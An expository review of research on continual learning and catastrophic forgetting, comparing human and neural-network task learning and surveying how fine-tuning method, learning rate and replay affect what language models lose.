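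People do not always learn better from blocked training than from mixed training. When the correct rules combined leaves and branches in a way that was hard to put into words, people scored equally well after either kind of training. Other researchers have found that mixed practice helps people learn sports, translation and mathematical concepts. The effect of blocking or mixing may also depend on how similar the tasks are. Menghi, Vigano and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, found that mixing two tasks hindered people more if the tasks had similar structures.

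Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, changed a standard network in two ways to reproduce the human results. One change made the signal for the current garden sluggish, so that it carried over from earlier trials:

$$c_t = (1 - \alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\,c_{t-1}.$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the current trial is in the north garden and 0 if it is in the south, and $c_t$ is the signal the network receives. In a long block of north trials, the signal settles at 1. If the gardens alternate and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the signal swings between 0.67 and 0.33, so the network gets a blurred cue on every trial. This makes mixed training harder for the network, as it was for people.

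The other change added a learning step after each ordinary one to strengthen the connections between each garden's signal and the units that carried useful information for that garden. Each signal came to switch on those units and switch off the ones that mattered only for the other garden. Training barely changes the weights of a unit that is switched off, so the network learned the second garden without losing what it had learned about the first.

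With both changes, the network did well after blocked training and worse after mixed training, and it made the same kind of error as people. Since the researchers designed the model to reproduce results they already had, its success shows only that the brain could work this way. Brain scans offer some independent support. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) describes scans of people who had learned the tree task in blocks. Activity in parts of their parietal and prefrontal cortex represented the two gardens in separate, roughly perpendicular patterns.

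### The plants and the dial

While the tree experiment compared orders of training, *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) varied how similar the second task was to the first. Its 305 online volunteers learned where six imaginary plants grew on a circular dial. For each plant, they set the dial to its summer location, saw the right answer, then did the same for winter. The angle between the two locations was the same for every plant, for example 120° clockwise, so anyone who noticed this rule could work out a plant's winter location from its summer one.

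After 120 trials, six new plants appeared without any announcement that the task had changed. The angle stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30° for the Near group, and shifted by 180° for the Far group. After another 120 trials, everyone went back to the first six plants but no longer saw the right answers for winter, so the researchers could see which rule people used for the old plants. The researchers also trained 305 networks, each on the exact sequence of trials that one volunteer had seen.

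Accuracy in this experiment ranges from 0 for an answer on the opposite side of the dial to 1 for a perfect answer, and guessing averages 0.5. Holton and colleagues measured transfer by how little accuracy fell when the new plants first appeared, and interference by how often people or networks applied the new rule to the old plants. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Result | People | Networks |
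|---|---|---|
| Transfer: advantage of an unchanged rule over Far | 0.19 to 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Transfer: advantage of Near over Far | 0.13 to 0.23 | 0.80 to 0.81 |
| Interference in the Near group | Nearly half switched to the new rule | All switched to the new rule |
| Interference in the Far group | Very few used the new rule | None |

People and networks both learned a new rule more easily when it was similar to the old one, but were then more likely to misapply it to the old plants. The networks' results were much more extreme. A network in the Far group began by applying the old rule to the new plants, which put its answers almost exactly opposite the right ones. People's answers were scattered around the dial, so they seem to have given up the old rule and started again.

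Holton and colleagues had predicted these results and found them in two separate samples, which is much stronger evidence than most experiments on brain stimulation provide. But the measure of interference needs some care. The researchers left out 21 of the 101 people in the Near group and 7 of the 101 in the Far group because they never learned the second rule. Someone who had used the first rule throughout would probably have shown no interference, so including them would narrow the gap between the groups. Using the wrong rule also moved an answer by only 30° in the Near group, which lowered accuracy from 1 to 0.83, whereas in the Far group it would have lowered accuracy to zero.

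People who used the new rule may not have forgotten the old one, either. Nobody had told them there were two tasks. They might reasonably have concluded that the seasons had changed for every plant, and they saw no winter answers to correct them. Testing how quickly they could relearn the old rule would help distinguish forgetting from a change of mind.

### Lumpers and splitters

Most people in the Near group either applied the new rule to the old plants or went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the former lumpers and the latter splitters, after Charles Darwin's terms for naturalists who preferred to merge species and those who preferred to divide them. There were 38 lumpers and 42 splitters.

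The researchers reproduced much of the difference in networks by changing only the size of the random starting weights between the plant inputs and the hidden layer (the units between input and output). Large starting weights lead to lazy learning, in which each plant already activates its own distinctive pattern in the hidden layer and training mostly changes how the network maps those patterns to outputs. Tiny starting weights lead to rich learning, in which training has to build the patterns, so they come to reflect what the plants have in common.

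| Average score | Splitters | Lazy networks | Lumpers | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when new plants appeared | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.06 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy for a plant whose winter location was never shown | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy for summer locations | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Lumpers were better at using the rule in new cases, while splitters were better at remembering summer locations, which followed no rule and had to be learned one by one. Splitters were also better at recalling whether a plant had appeared in the first or second half of the experiment (90% correct, against 76% for lumpers). Differences in general ability or effort would have made one group better at everything, so this pattern is good evidence that the two groups learned in different ways. It is weaker evidence that any one person has to choose between the two ways of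 learning, because the comparison is across people. Holton and colleagues don't know whether someone who is a lumper in this task would be one in another.

### Why sharing speeds learning and puts old knowledge at risk

Each plant has its own input, so training the networks on new plants never changes the connections from the old plants' inputs to the hidden layer. It can interfere with the answers for old plants only by changing the connections from the hidden layer to the output, which all the plants share.

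Suppose that an old plant and a new plant activate hidden patterns of length one, at an angle $\theta$ to each other. If training on the new plant changes the shared connections in a way that raises one of its outputs by $c$, the same output for the old plant changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{old}} = c \cos\theta.$$

If the patterns point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the old plant's output changes as much as the new one's, which helps if both plants follow the same rule and does harm if they don't. If the patterns are perpendicular, the cosine is zero, so the old plant's output doesn't change, but earlier learning doesn't help with the new plant. The closest angle between the two sets of patterns averaged 0.5° in the rich networks (a cosine of almost exactly 1) and 75° in the lazy networks (a cosine of 0.26).

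In the main experiment the networks all began with small weights, yet those in the Far group kept the tasks apart. The reason lies in the way the networks gave their answers, as the cosine and sine of the summer angle $s$ and the winter angle $w$. Shifting the rule by 180° reverses the sign of the two winter numbers. Multiplying the old and new outputs together and adding the results then gives

$$\cos^2 s + \sin^2 s - \cos^2 w - \sin^2 w = 0,$$

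so the two sets of answers are perpendicular. Hidden units that produce the old answers are no use for the new ones, and the network has to develop others. Holton and colleagues observed that these networks made little progress at first and ended up with twice as many dimensions of activity in the hidden layer. With a shift of 30°, the same sum is 1.87 out of a possible 2, so the network can simply adjust what it has.

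"Dissimilar" has a specific meaning in this experiment, and dissimilar tasks can still interfere with each other. The two gardens in the tree experiment had unrelated rules, but standard networks still forgot the first. The same trees appeared in both gardens and needed different answers, whereas Holton and colleagues used new plants for the second task. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* treats the similarity of the inputs and the similarity of the required responses as separate influences on transfer and forgetting. Partial similarity seems especially risky. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, both people and a network showed interference when two tasks depended on similar but not identical features.

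### How far the comparison goes

The plant networks had only about 800 weights and lacked the nonlinear operations that nearly all practical networks rely on. Holton and colleagues found the same main effects in slightly more complex networks, but they didn't test a large language model. They also didn't record brain activity, so nobody knows whether lumpers and splitters represent the plants as rich and lazy networks do. The networks also needed 100 times as much training as the people.

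The human experiment took about 35 minutes, which left little time for replay or sleep to protect the first task. Holton and colleagues tested networks with replay, separate modules or protection for important weights, but lazy learning better matched the splitters' combination of little interference and poor generalization. With more time, people might be able to avoid interference in another way, keeping the old rule without giving up so much transfer.

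Later experiments on the same task suggest that keeping tasks apart helps only under some conditions. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) compared a single network of 50 units with one divided into two modules of 25, one for each set of plants. The two designs did about equally well when the starting weights were large. When the weights started small and the two sets followed different rules, the single network lost much of its accuracy on the old plants, while the divided network kept nearly all of it. But the divided network transferred little of what it had learned to the new plants, even when the rule had not changed and sharing would have done no harm.

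The single network's accuracy on the old plants fell most in the Far condition, where Holton and colleagues' networks had forgotten nothing. This may be partly because using the wrong rule causes a much larger error there. In an earlier version of the study, *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), the network shifted most towards the new rule in the Near condition, even though its accuracy fell more in the Far condition. Still, the network evidently forgot something in the Far condition, so the complete protection Holton and colleagues found there may depend on the type of network.

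The researchers also helped the divided network by sending each plant to the correct module, an advantage few learners have. Requests to a language model don't come labeled with the skill they require, and a good answer may need both an old skill and a new one.

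## What language models lose when they are fine-tuned

A lawyer might ask a language model to explain a contract clause in German and format the answer as a table. Fine-tuning the model on legal material could improve its legal knowledge but damage its German and its formatting. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found a loss of roughly this kind in *CapTrack*, where they tested Qwen 3 Next, an open model with 80 billion weights. After training on legal data, its score on multilingual tasks fell by 16.4%, while its scores rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and by 0.7% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. A developer who ran only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would think the training had done no harm.

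### Seven models trained on law and medicine

Thede and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen (Alibaba), Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google) families, the smallest with 4 billion weights. They chose models that could already follow instructions because companies usually adapt these instead of starting from a pretrained model. They trained the models on legal or medical material mixed with general examples, and ran 28 existing benchmarks before and after. They sorted the results into what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default (such as how long its answers are) and how reliably it carries out instructions (such as using a software tool correctly). All changes are relative to the original score, so a fall from 80 to 72 counts as 10%.

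The training method made a large difference. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.7%, but direct preference optimization lowered them by less than 3%. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request and trains the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the other. The gap remained when Thede and colleagues matched the training conditions. Preference training also undid some of the damage when it came after supervised fine-tuning. Llama models' scores for following instructions were 13.5% below the original after supervised fine-tuning alone and 1.7% below after both.

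The three families also lost different things. The table shows changes after supervised fine-tuning on legal data, averaged over models of different sizes.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, maths and code | Little change | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Covering the expected points in an answer | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Attempting incomplete requests | Little change | −17.5% | −54.9% |
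| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

Qwen looks like the safest choice here, but it was vulnerable on multilingual tasks. Llama's scores on those tasks fell by up to 29.4%, while Gemma's barely changed. A developer therefore needs to know which capabilities matter before picking the most stable model family. Larger models held up better on some measures, such as citing the right source, but not overall.

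The largest falls in the table are the least clear cases of loss. A model that writes short answers with few lists may still be able to write long ones, and a busy lawyer might prefer the short answers. Thede and colleagues accept that some of these changes are harmful only in some applications. Their average fall of 12.7% combines such measures with accuracy, so it doesn't mean that a typical model lost 12.7% of its ability. The falls in the multilingual scores are more worrying because those scores measure accuracy.

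The legal content doesn't seem to have caused the losses. When Thede and colleagues trained the mid-sized models on the same amount of general material instead, some capabilities declined more than with legal training and others less, with neither consistently better. Two techniques that keep a model closer to its original weights reduced the losses, but also the improvement on legal tasks.

### How an average can hide a loss

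Averaging over different capabilities can hide a loss, and so can averaging over the questions in a single test. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but it may have lost 100 right answers and gained 100 others. This matters for factual questions because learning the name of one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts lost and gained answers separately.

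Some of the lost answers will have been lucky guesses. With four options, a model that guesses gets about three questions wrong for every one it gets right, so 300 wrong answers suggest about 100 lucky ones. The share of all questions that should go from right to wrong by luck alone is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{after}}),$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $k$ is the number of options. In the example this is $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$, or 30 questions, so the model probably knew about 70 of the 100 answers it lost. The correction covers guessing but not every kind of chance. Harmon and colleagues let the models choose their words with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would answer some questions differently on a second run.

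Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, tested on 12 benchmarks, most losses were low to moderate, and far smaller than earlier research on forgetting had suggested. Pretrained models lost some knowledge when they were trained to follow instructions or to reason, but they gained more in mathematics. Further pretraining on code or mathematics brought few gains elsewhere, and the mathematics models lost more than the code models. For one code model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the change in average accuracy suggested little forgetting, while an item-by-item count showed a moderate amount.

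Larger models generally lost less, a pattern Thede and colleagues did not find. After training on instructions or reasoning, models often lost the most in a category called culture. That category contained only two tests, one about sports and one about recommending films, so it is a poor measure of cultural knowledge in general.

### Lost ability and changed behaviour

A model can also seem to have lost knowledge that it still has. A coding model asked who was president of the United States might bury its answer in computer code, and a marking program that expects a fixed format would record an error. Harmon and colleagues found that such models seemed to have forgotten a lot when given plain requests, but much less when the requests included a few worked examples showing the format. Some other models trained on code answered multiple-choice questions with a number from one of the options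 instead of that option's letter.

Worked examples brought back many of the coding models' answers, so much of their apparent forgetting was a change in behaviour, like SmolLM3's habit of answering everything briefly, rather than a loss of ability. Showing that an ability is gone is harder, because another prompt might still recover it. A user who asks in the usual way gets a bad answer in either case, but a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know which has happened.

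Translation is a good way to test for the difference because a program can check which language the model used. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to translate between English and five other languages, including German and Czech. They then tested it on translations it had not been trained to do. The table gives translation quality as a COMET score, an automatic measure that agrees well with human judgements.

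| | Before training | Trained with English instructions | Trained with instructions in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality on practised translations | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| Quality from English into Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian | 71.8 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Quality between two of the five languages | 63.8 | 57.2 | 70.9 |
| Right language used between two of the five | 85.1% | 22.1% | 82.0% |

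Translation into Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian improved even though the training data contained none of these languages, which is a clear case of transfer. Translation from German into Czech, for example, got worse, even though the model had trained on both languages. Every German sentence in the training data was paired with an English translation, so the model apparently learned to translate German into English regardless of the instructions. Training with instructions in the target language largely prevented this, and translation quality then rose above its original level.

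This was a separate training run, so it doesn't prove that the first model could still translate German into Czech. It does show that the loss was avoidable and that much of the problem was choosing the wrong language. Training on more data did more damage. When Liu and Niehues used 54 million sentence pairs instead of 117,000, small translation-only models scored close to zero on some translations they hadn't practised.

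### Whether mathematics training helps elsewhere

Developers often train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers, and they hope that better reasoning will carry over to other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested this by training two versions of the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. One version learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer.

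| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Recognizing invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both versions improved at science as well as mathematics. On the other four tests, the supervised version got worse and the reinforcement-learning version got better, though its gain in following instructions was small. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised run also used a learning rate 50 times higher.

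Some of the low scores also look like changes in behaviour. Recognizing invented facts is a yes-or-no task, so guessing should score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% is probably not answering in the expected form, and even the original model, at 35.7%, may have the same problem. When asked to write a resignation email, the supervised model included words such as "hmm" and "wait", presumably picked up from the worked solutions.

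Huan and colleagues also compared other models trained for reasoning, most of them already released. They divided each model's relative improvement on other tasks by its relative improvement in mathematics, so a negative result means the model got better at mathematics but worse at the other tasks. On other reasoning tasks, such as science and planning, eight of the nine models trained by supervised learning had positive results. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as holding a conversation about a passage, all nine had negative results, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had positive ones.

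The two groups had different starting points, which weakens this evidence in favour of reinforcement learning. All six reinforcement learning models began as pretrained models with no instruction training, whereas seven of the nine supervised models began as instruction-tuned models and so had more capabilities to lose. The experiment with Qwen3-14B avoids this problem because both versions began from the same weights.

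### An average fall of 33 points

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses. It compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Eight specialized in mathematics, eight in programming and three in estimating the nutritional content of meals. General capability scores fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points from an average starting score of about 76. This is a relative fall of about 44%, compared with 12.7% in Thede and colleagues' study.

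Two of the 11 scores in that average explain much of the difference. Both come from the nutrition models, which Tang and colleagues trained on 40,000 English meal descriptions, repeated ten times. The share of answers in the same language as the question fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. The score for identifying requests unrelated to food fell from 98.8% to 22.6%, and the models gave a carbohydrate estimate even for "Hello, world!" Without these two scores, the average fall is 23.7 points.

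Several of the other nine scores measure the form of an answer. The multilingual mathematics score, for example, records only whether the model introduced its answer with the right word in the right language, not whether the answer was correct. Another score records whether a program contains exactly three lines of comments. The mathematics and programming models had learned mostly from long chains of reasoning, which probably changed their style more than legal training would.

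The form of the answers can't easily explain the whole decline, though. The programming models' scores fell by an average of 20.8 points on three tests of reading comprehension and one of planning, all of which required correct answers. A failure to give any clear answer would also count as an error on those tests, so some of this drop may still reflect changed behaviour rather than lost ability.

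In the proposed remedy, the fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then receives the question and that answer, with instructions to keep the answer unless it contains a clear error or breaks a requirement. In one example, the task was to find the remainder of a polynomial division and respond only in lowercase letters. On its own, the original model used lowercase but made an arithmetic mistake, while the fine-tuned model got the right remainder but used capitals. When given the fine-tuned model's answer, the original model gave the right remainder in lowercase.

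On a set of competition problems, the original mathematics models averaged 11.3%, the fine-tuned ones 56.0% and the combination 53.8%. On general capabilities, the combination averaged within 2.2 points of the original models. These are impressive results for a method that needs no training. But the method works by bringing back the original weights, so it doesn't repair the fine-tuned model or show whether the missing abilities survived in it. The method also requires two models for every request, and the original model has to judge the other's answer well. When Tang and colleagues supplied answers from models altered to stop refusing harmful requests, the original models passed on most of the harmful content.

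Tang and colleagues found little loss to repair in 11 models trained by reinforcement learning, whose scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by an average of only 0.2 points. These models may have had less ability to lose, because they scored only 37% or 59% before that training, while the mathematics and programming models averaged 71% and 75% before theirs.

### A lighter touch

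Fine-tuning can also leave most scores nearly unchanged. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, taught Qwen3-8B to write Form, a programming language that particle physicists use to handle very long algebraic expressions. The training froze the original weights and adjusted a set of added weights equal to 0.5% of the total. The model went from solving none of 664 programming tasks to solving 97.7%.

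| Test | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 9,183 | 76.5% | 73.9% |
| School mathematics | 200 | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| Python programming | 164 | 63.4% | 62.8% |

The mathematics score fell by three questions and the Python score by one, which could easily be chance. The drop in general knowledge is probably real because that test was much longer.

The small number of trained weights may not be what protected the model, since Liu and Niehues found about as much forgetting when they trained a small set of added weights as when they trained all of a model's weights. The three tests also don't measure how well the model follows instructions or uses other languages, two of the capabilities that suffered most in the other studies. Qwen 3 Next would also have appeared undamaged on a general knowledge test.

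The choice of examples strongly affected what the model learned. Chargeishvili trained another version on 2,465 examples, all precisely specified tasks. It did almost as well on similar tasks as the version trained on a wider mixture, but when the requests were more open-ended, only 29% of its programs ran, compared with 83% for the other version. The wider mixture was also larger, but in an earlier test about half of it gave nearly the full benefit. Even the narrow training improved the model's open-ended work, since none of the original model's programs ran when it was given the same requests, although Chargeishvili describes the narrower version's result as a collapse.

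## Experiments on what causes the losses in fine-tuning

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the supervised model and the reinforcement-learning model differed in both the source of their training answers and their learning rate, so either difference could have caused the supervised model's losses. Researchers have to change one at a time to find out which did.

### Learning from the model's own answers

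In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and compared the best results each method could reach. As the reinforcement-learning models improved at the new task, their average score on six older tests barely changed. Supervised models that reached similar scores on the new task lost much more on the older tests. The same difference appeared when they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and then tested it on opening and closing drawers.

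Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could affect forgetting. The model trains on its own answers, and it also learns to avoid the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately with two other methods and found that only the first reduced forgetting. A model that trained only on its own correct answers kept its old capabilities about as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. A model that trained on other models' answers, both right and wrong, forgot about as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

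In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with models from two families. They trained the supervised models to imitate correct answers from a much larger Llama model. The table gives gain and retention in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Supervised gain | Supervised retention | Reinforcement gain | Reinforcement retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
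| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

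Chen and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training. It still forgot a lot, presumably because those answers became less typical of the model as training changed it. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing the penalty made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

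### How far training moves a model

Shenfeld and colleagues think that training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting because it changes the model's behaviour less. They measure the change by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one, the divergence on a question $x$ is

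$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Shenfeld and colleagues average this measure over questions from the new task. The average is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the fine-tuned model hardly ever gives answers that the original gave often.

One experiment tested the idea on a small image network that had learned to recognize both clothes and handwritten digits. For digits, any answer of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all acceptable for a picture of a 4. The network was then trained further on digits alone to measure how much it forgot about clothes.

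Suppose the original network gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd one 0.04, so it is right 80% of the time. One fine-tuned version gives each even digit a probability of 0.198. Another gives "0" a probability of 0.95 and each of the other even digits 0.01. Both versions are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence from the original network is 0.43 for the first and 2.09 for the second. Supervised labels that map every even digit to 0 push the network towards the larger change. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever correct answers the network already gives, so it tends to raise all their probabilities together.

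In the real network, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and results from both training methods fell on the same curve. The size of the weight change accounted for at most 58%. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would minimize the divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the training method affected forgetting only through the answers it led the network to give.

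There is a mathematical reason to expect that training a model on its own answers will keep it close to where it started. If we discard a model's wrong answers, the distribution of those that remain is closer to the original than any other distribution that is always right. (Closeness here is the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped.) If the original model is right with probability $p$, the distance is $-\log p$, which is 0.22 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 4.6 for one that is right 1% of the time. A model that almost never succeeds at a task therefore has to change a lot, whatever the method. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from the model's starting behaviour. Reinforcement learning may not even be possible for a completely new skill. Qwen3-8B solved none of Chargeishvili's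 Form programming tasks before training, so there would have been few correct answers to reward.

KL divergence predicts forgetting less well in language models. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, while Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to 27%. Chen and colleagues pooled tasks with divergences ranging from below 50 for general knowledge to 1,255 for arithmetic puzzles, which probably weakened the correlation. But the prediction also failed within a single task. When a small Qwen model learned general knowledge from its own earlier answers, the divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points on other tests. When it learned from another model's answers, the divergence was higher, at 9.2, but it lost less, 11.9 points.

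Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning differently. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that supervised fine-tuning averages over answers from the target, whereas reinforcement learning averages over answers from the model being trained. Chen and colleagues simulated a model's behaviour as a curve. When the curve had a single hump, covering a new target reduced the overlap with the old behaviour by 0.64 under supervised fine-tuning and 0.70 under reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the curve began with two humps, supervised fine-tuning reduced the overlap by 0.12, but reinforcement learning moved the second hump to the target and left the first almost unchanged. A language model can already behave in many different ways, so it is probably more like the two-hump curve, though the simulation is far too simple to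 establish this.

### Lower learning rates and smaller batches

Joshi and colleagues dispute that a model must learn from its own answers to keep its other capabilities. In their tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, they changed only the learning rate and batch size of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

| | Tool use | Average of six older tests | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | 65.0% | 73.3% |
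| Learning rate 0.00005, batches of 64 | 67.4% | 54.3% | 40.1% |
| Learning rate 0.00001, batches of 16 | 66.3% | 63.5% | 69.9% |

The gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on the tool-use test, which is one question out of 97, but retained 9.27 points more on the older tests.

Joshi and colleagues also trained the model on chemistry and then on tool use. With the higher learning rate in both stages, it reached 64% on tool use but lost much of its chemistry ability. When they lowered the learning rate and batch size for the tool-use stage alone, it learned to use the tools and kept its chemistry ability. It did about as well as a model trained by self-distillation, an on-policy method that Shenfeld's group had developed to prevent forgetting. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer without the example answer, and learns to match the next-token probabilities of a copy that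 is given the example.

They then repeated some of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Each cell in the table gives gain followed by retention.

| Model and new task | Supervised, earlier settings | Supervised, gentler settings | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
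| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, following instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

The gentler settings removed more than 80% of the loss in every case and, on general knowledge, also increased the gain. Reinforcement learning still retained more in the smaller model, but most of the very large difference that Chen and colleagues reported came from the settings.

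Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate. It reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same score on the new task even after ten passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues may have succeeded because they also used smaller batches, which gave the model four to eight times as many training steps per pass. It is also unclear what learning rate Chen and colleagues originally used for their larger models, because their paper gives a rate that is a tenth of the one in their released training script. Joshi and colleagues used the script's rate and reproduced the severe forgetting.

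Joshi and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Shenfeld and colleagues, who tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and batches as small as 16. With a setting inside that range, Joshi and colleagues' model gained 34.6 points on the same kind of chemistry questions and lost only 1.4 on other tasks. Their model was larger, but Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off in models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. When Joshi and colleagues repeated a later experiment by Shenfeld's group, they had trouble getting as much forgetting as the group had reported, and they don't know why.

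On-policy training did better on at least one task. When Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer bar exam questions, supervised fine-tuning at its best setting gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation, an on-policy method, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Math scores fell by about 19 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 2 after self-distillation. With losses on older capabilities limited to 3 points, supervised fine-tuning could gain only 7.3 points, compared with 18.5 for self-distillation. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates, though it took about 1.9 times as much computing.

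Joshi and colleagues' results count against the claim that only on-policy training preserves old capabilities. But they are compatible with the claim that a model forgets less if its behaviour changes less, since a low learning rate may also keep the KL divergence small. The distance the weights moved didn't predict which of their runs would forget badly, and Shenfeld and colleagues also found that it predicted forgetting poorly. Comparing the KL divergence of the two tool-use models would be a simple test of whether the two accounts agree.

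### Replay and spare capacity

A low learning rate limits the damage without any information about what the model should keep. Replay supplies that information. Marek and colleagues compared two versions of the replay term in their training objective: the ordinary next-token prediction loss on the old text, and the KL divergence between the original and current models' predictions on that text.

The two versions train the model towards different predictions. Suppose an old text contains the words "the capital of Peru". After "the capital of", the original model may well have given France a higher probability than Peru. The ordinary loss pushes the model towards Peru, which is new learning. The KL version has no effect until the model's predictions start to change, and then it pulls them back towards the original ones.

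This difference mattered when Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta hasn't released Llama's pretraining data, so the researchers replayed text from another model's training data. With the ordinary loss, the model forgot more than it did without replay. The KL version almost eliminated the forgetting.

The KL version worked equally well with text written by the model itself. To get this text, Marek and colleagues gave the model only the marker that begins a document, and it produced the kind of text it had seen in pretraining, such as the title of a clinical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. A developer can therefore use replay without having kept any of the old data.

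However, replay can't create space in a full network. In the experiment with English and Spanish, Marek and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the weight on the replay term. In the nearly full model, a higher $\lambda$ preserved more English but allowed less improvement in Spanish. No value avoided this trade-off, whereas the model with room to spare could avoid it.

The researchers also trained a range of models until they reached a fixed level of Spanish or had made 100 passes through the data. With weak replay, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. Small models and heavily pretrained ones did not reach it when replay was strong. This failure is much better evidence of a real limit than forgetting alone, because strong replay trained the models to keep their English.

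With replay, models with enough capacity could also train at a high learning rate with little forgetting, and so reach the Spanish target much sooner than at a low rate. Models pretrained at a high rate forgot less later, probably because a high rate leads to a flatter minimum of the loss. If the loss on the old task rises as $0.5d^2$ instead of $2d^2$, where $d$ is the distance the weights move, the same movement raises that loss by a quarter as much.

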